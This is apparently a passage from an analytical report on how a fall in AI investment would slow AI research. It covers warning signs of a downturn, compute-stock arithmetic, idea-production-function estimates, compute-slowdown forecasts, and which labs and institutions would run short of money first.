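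Character.AI's problems were mostly specific to the company. Families had sued it over the deaths of users who were minors, a risk few other AI companies face to the same degree. Its founders had also left for Google in 2024, in a licence-and-hire deal like the later one with Windsurf. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, much of which went to Character.AI's early investors, so they did far better than the auction price suggests. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about demand for AI in general. But it shows how quickly a startup can lose its value after its leading researchers leave, and that valuations from a boom are a poor guide to what a buyer will pay in a forced sale.

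### Signs of a turn

Several developments would suggest that the boom was ending:

- **Flat revenue at several labs.** If only one lab stops growing, its customers may simply have moved to a competitor. OpenAI's two flat months could be an example.
- **Large funding rounds that fail or close at a lower valuation.** OpenAI's unfinished round is an early warning, but Anthropic's successful offering points the other way.
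- **Lower spending plans at the big cloud companies.** This would probably matter most, since they buy so many of the chips.
- **A sharp fall in the price of renting chips.** Better chips gradually make old ones cheaper in any case, but a sudden drop across all types would suggest that companies had built too much.
- **Higher borrowing costs.** Up to November, lenders were asking for hardly any more extra interest from financially strong companies, and slightly more from weaker ones.
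- **Broken contracts.** Labs might use their exit clauses, or lenders might call on the chip makers' guarantees.
- **Price cuts that outweigh growth in use.** Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

A downturn would probably show up in venture capital totals later than in most of these signs, because companies often announce rounds late and one very large round can hide a fall in all the others.

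## How much would a fall in investment slow AI research?

A deep and lasting fall in investment would slow AI research a lot, though probably after a delay of a year or more. If research effort stopped growing, the idea production function suggests that the growth of algorithmic efficiency would halve in about one to three years. Progress would continue, because labs could keep finding improvements with the researchers and chips they already had. A short dip would slow research much less, especially if the labs quickly returned to their earlier plans.

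### Why research would slow later than investment

Investment adds to a stock of chips, buildings and skilled staff. That stock keeps growing as long as companies add more than they lose, even if they add less than the year before. A modest fall in investment would therefore slow the growth of research effort. A deeper fall would stop that growth, and only a very deep or long one would make research effort shrink.

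The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the computing power installed so far would equal about 1.1 years of sales at the current pace. Installed computing power would then rise by 92% over the next year if sales stayed flat, and by 46% if sales halved.

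Old chips wear out or become too expensive to run, but this would hardly matter at first. If sales had been growing at the same rate, sales five years ago would have been about 1% of today's. If chips last five years, the world's stock of AI computing power would shrink only if sales almost stopped.

A single lab could lose compute much sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they need cash to keep using it. If one of them stopped paying, the chips would go to another customer, probably at a lower price, and that customer might not use them for research.

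New data centres would also keep opening for a while, because companies order them years in advance. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long developers have to wait for additional compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
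| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A startup that rents its chips could run short of computing power within weeks of a failed funding round. A large lab might still be moving into new data centres two years after investors lost interest, if construction was still funded. The time it takes to build data centres would also slow a recovery. If companies cancelled data centres in 2027 and changed their minds in 2029, the replacements might not open until 2031.

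Savings delay the effect too, but less than they appear to. OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years at its 2026 rate of cash use. If it expected no more funding, however, it would probably start saving at once. To make the money last five years, it would have to reduce its cash use from $45 billion a year to $26 billion, a cut of 42%. (Its total spending would fall by a smaller percentage, because sales pay for part of it.)

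Researchers who lose their jobs can move to other employers, as those at Windsurf and Character.AI did. The field then keeps most of their skills, but they may have to abandon unfinished projects. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) describes a scenario in which the American technology sector loses 2.5 million jobs after an AI bubble bursts. That is more than ten times the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States, so most of those affected would not be AI researchers.

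A fall in share prices could also make it harder to keep researchers. Stock awards made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026. If its shares lost half their value, then to keep pay the same Anthropic would have to grant twice as many shares or pay roughly $550 million more in cash each quarter, which it could otherwise spend on compute.

### If research effort stopped growing

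The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the slowdown:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, while λ and β again reflect duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. If R stays constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β × (1 + β × g0 × t)

where g0 is the growth rate of efficiency when effort stops growing and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate after t years is therefore g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t). If growth was steady beforehand, β × g0 equals λ × g_R, where g_R is the earlier growth rate of effort. This gives

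g(t) = g0 / (1 + λ × g_R × t)

The growth rate halves after 1 / (λ × g_R) years. With λ = 1 and effort growing by 0.86 log points a year, as in Tadepalli's baseline, it halves in about 1.2 years. If effort had doubled only every two years (0.35 log points a year), the growth rate would take about 2.9 years to halve.

The faster research effort grew in the past, the more sharply progress would slow if that growth stopped. If labs needed 2.4 times as much effort each year as the year before to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, ideas must have been getting harder to find very quickly, and nothing would offset this once effort stopped growing.

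The next table compares four paths for research effort. All four start from Tadepalli's figures of 0.92 log points a year for efficiency and 0.86 for effort, and assume λ = 1.

| Research effort from now on | Efficiency growth after one year | Efficiency growth after five years | Total gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | 0.92 | 0.92 | 100-fold |
| Doubles every two years | 0.64 | 0.41 | 15-fold |
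| Stops growing | 0.49 | 0.17 | 6-fold |
| Halves at once, then stays constant | 0.32 | 0.15 | 3.4-fold |

If research effort stopped growing, five years of research would bring about as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. If labs also cut effort in half, five years would bring only as much as 16 months at that pace. Halving effort would thus reduce progress over the five years by only about a third, because researchers who advance more slowly also use up the easy ideas more slowly.

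The effect of a temporary freeze depends on what happens afterwards. If research effort stays constant for two years and then resumes growing at its old rate from where it stopped, efficiency at the end of the freeze is about ten months behind where it would have been. The delay then grows towards two years, because effort remains two years behind permanently. If the labs instead catch up immediately to the staff and compute they had originally planned, the gap gradually closes.

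### How far to trust the calculation

The results depend on λ. If λ is 0.5 because half the work is duplicated, the freeze takes 2.3 years to halve efficiency growth instead of 1.2. A sudden halving of effort would at first reduce growth by 29% instead of 50%.

The calculation also assumes steady growth before the freeze, but the frontier labs have sped up their hiring since 2022. If efficiency growth hasn't yet caught up with the faster growth in effort, that growth in efficiency would fall more slowly than the formula implies. The halving time would then be between the 1.2 years for recent effort growth and the 2.9 years for the slower pace.

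More importantly, the formula covers only algorithmic efficiency, and AI models have also improved because developers trained them with more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce spending on compute if their investments fail to earn revenue. It estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute and expects the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. If such investment stopped, the report expects further gains to depend more on better algorithms.

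But better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Suppose training compute has been growing 3.6-fold a year, or 1.28 log points, and algorithmic efficiency by 0.92 log points, so that effective compute has been growing by 2.20 log points a year. If training compute and research effort both stopped growing, only the efficiency gains would remain. After a year, those gains would have slowed to 0.49 log points a year, so effective compute would be growing at less than a quarter of its former rate.

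That is probably too pessimistic for the first year or two, because a lab could give a larger share of its chips to training. Epoch AI expected that this alone could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed. But those chips would come from experiments or from serving customers.

### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

A slowdown in compute growth is likelier than a complete freeze. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how it would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They started from three assumptions:

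1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Efficiency follows the idea production function, with experimental compute as the only input.
3. Training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Together with the assumptions, these trends imply that time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would also halve time-horizon growth.

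Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, which had compute growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, AI would reach 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029, on tasks that take a person a month. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI would reach the easier ones before compute slowed. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone four doublings past the slowdown would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it would arrive 56 months late.

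Leaving human researchers out of the main model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Labs would probably also hire more slowly in a funding slump.

Limited evidence suggests a stable link between compute and time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family used nearly the same training methods. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used compute.

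The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing gains, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven, so their main forecast could understate the effect of a slowdown. METR's more recent figures also show time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every seven months in the 2019–2025 trend that Whitfill and colleagues quote. All the projected dates may therefore be too late, even if the proportional slowdown is right.

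Epoch AI argues in its forecast that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see how much revenue it brings before deciding on the next one. Each tenfold increase also takes about a year longer than the one before, because it needs larger data centres, new power plants and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, whereas the trend in 2025 pointed to 2030.

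No such slowdown has appeared yet. Epoch AI's forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute grew 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. They can grow faster than the industry because many of the world's AI chips still belong to or serve others. Epoch AI notes in a 2026 article that once the top labs use a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how quickly chip makers increase production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large further acceleration would be hard to finance even without a slump.

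Many forecasts of AI progress leave out the possibility of a slump. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens to AI. ronbodkin considers this reasonable for about two years, "absent a market crash". If there were a crash, progress would come later than such forecasts predict.

### What a six-week delay shows

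In a small real-world case of a slowdown, Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

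The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic keeps its staff, money and chips, and what its researchers learn in those six weeks can improve the model they train afterwards. A funding slump would also delay training, but it would reduce the resources for experiments too.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's estimate, since a company can lose an important part of its lead while hardly changing when the field as a whole reaches a given level.

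The AI Futures Project expects measures that directly limit research to have a much larger effect. If companies waited 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, full automation of that research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later.

The project's estimate for a cap on research compute is closer to what would happen in a slump. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. In their illustrative example, this research uses 64% of a company's compute, so the cap would cut its share by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating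 rate. One likely reason the delay isn't longer is that the project expects AI to be doing much of the research soon, which would leave little time for the cut to take effect.

### Who would run out of money first

Startups without revenue would be the most vulnerable to a fall in investment. A company such as Safe Superintelligence needs new investors or a buyer once its cash runs out. Startups with small seed rounds would usually reach that point sooner, but most of them do little frontier research. Losing a few startups that focus on research could slow AI research more.

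Labs that sell a lot but still lose money would come next. They could keep operating by serving customers and cutting research, which takes longer than sales to bring in money. OpenAI is currently more exposed than Anthropic because it has larger losses and an unfinished funding round. But Anthropic has compute commitments, so a fall in customer demand could hurt it just as badly.

Universities depend much less on venture capital. Their AI groups would lose money mainly if governments became disappointed with AI, as they did in the late 1980s, or if companies cut research grants and donations of compute. University endowments that hold shares in AI companies would also lose value. But a slump could also help universities, because chips would be cheaper to rent and fewer companies could outbid them for professors and graduates.

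Large technology companies would be the most likely to carry on. Westwood, an investment manager, puts the capital spending of the largest American cloud companies at $650 billion, about 90% of the cash their businesses generate. They could therefore pay for it without new investors, but if that cash fell by more than about 10%, they would have to borrow more or build less. A slump that caused such a fall might also make borrowing more expensive.

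Governments could replace part of the lost funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American labs might turn to military work if the boom ended, and notes that the Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Public money might keep these labs in business but shift their research from general-purpose assistants towards intelligence analysis and weapons.

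The same article predicts that China would withstand a slump better because its technology companies draw on more varied sources of money. ByteDance's own profits and China's state funds are two such sources. But Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from, so a fall in American venture capital could slow AI research in both countries while shrinking America's lead.

### What could make up for lost money

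If a fall in spending made compute and staff cheaper, research would fall by less than spending. Suppose a lab halves its research budget, of which three quarters goes to compute and the rest to staff. If compute becomes 30% cheaper and pay falls by 20%, research effort falls by only 31%. Cloud companies with idle data centres would have good reason to cut their prices, as the owners of unused optical fibre did after the dot-com bust. But a lab with long contracts would still have to pay the old prices for compute it had already ordered, so the main beneficiaries would be startups, universities and other customers free to shop around.

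Better chips would also limit the slowdown. The performance of machine-learning hardware doubles about every 1.9 years, so a constant budget would buy more compute each year if chip prices stayed the same. With three quarters of research spending going to compute and no growth in staff, research effort would still grow by about 0.27 log points a year. Under Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency would eventually double every 2.4 years, compared with every nine months now. A long slump could also slow the improvement in chips, because chip makers would have less money for research.

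Labs might waste less effort as well. Competing labs keep many results secret, so several of them probably run the same experiments. If they merged or published more, the field could lose some researchers without a proportional drop in discoveries. But there is no good measure of how much work they duplicate, and managers can't easily tell in advance which projects are redundant. The studies of venture capital in recessions suggest that investors tend to cut funding for unusual ideas, which are the least likely to be duplicates.

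AI agents could replace some of the researchers whom labs could no longer afford. They are less useful as a replacement for compute, because they run on it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a formula that combines research labour L and compute K. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress and ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, even unlimited research labour can't raise Y above 32. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is only 2. Labs would have a lot of room to compensate for lost staff in the first case and very little in the second, and nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research.

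As AI gets cheaper, labs can run more agents on the same budget. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But part of that fall comes from research that a slump in investment would slow, so labs couldn't count on prices continuing to drop at the same rate.

If AI improves quickly enough in both efficiency and capability, its research labour could sustain progress without any growth in staff or chips. The lower of the two returns in Tadepalli's simulations has a median of 0.99, almost exactly 1, the value at which progress would settle at a constant rate. But the 95% range runs from 0.44, where AI labour would only make the slowdown more gradual, to 2.21, where progress would accelerate despite the fall in investment. The model also leaves out experimental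 compute.
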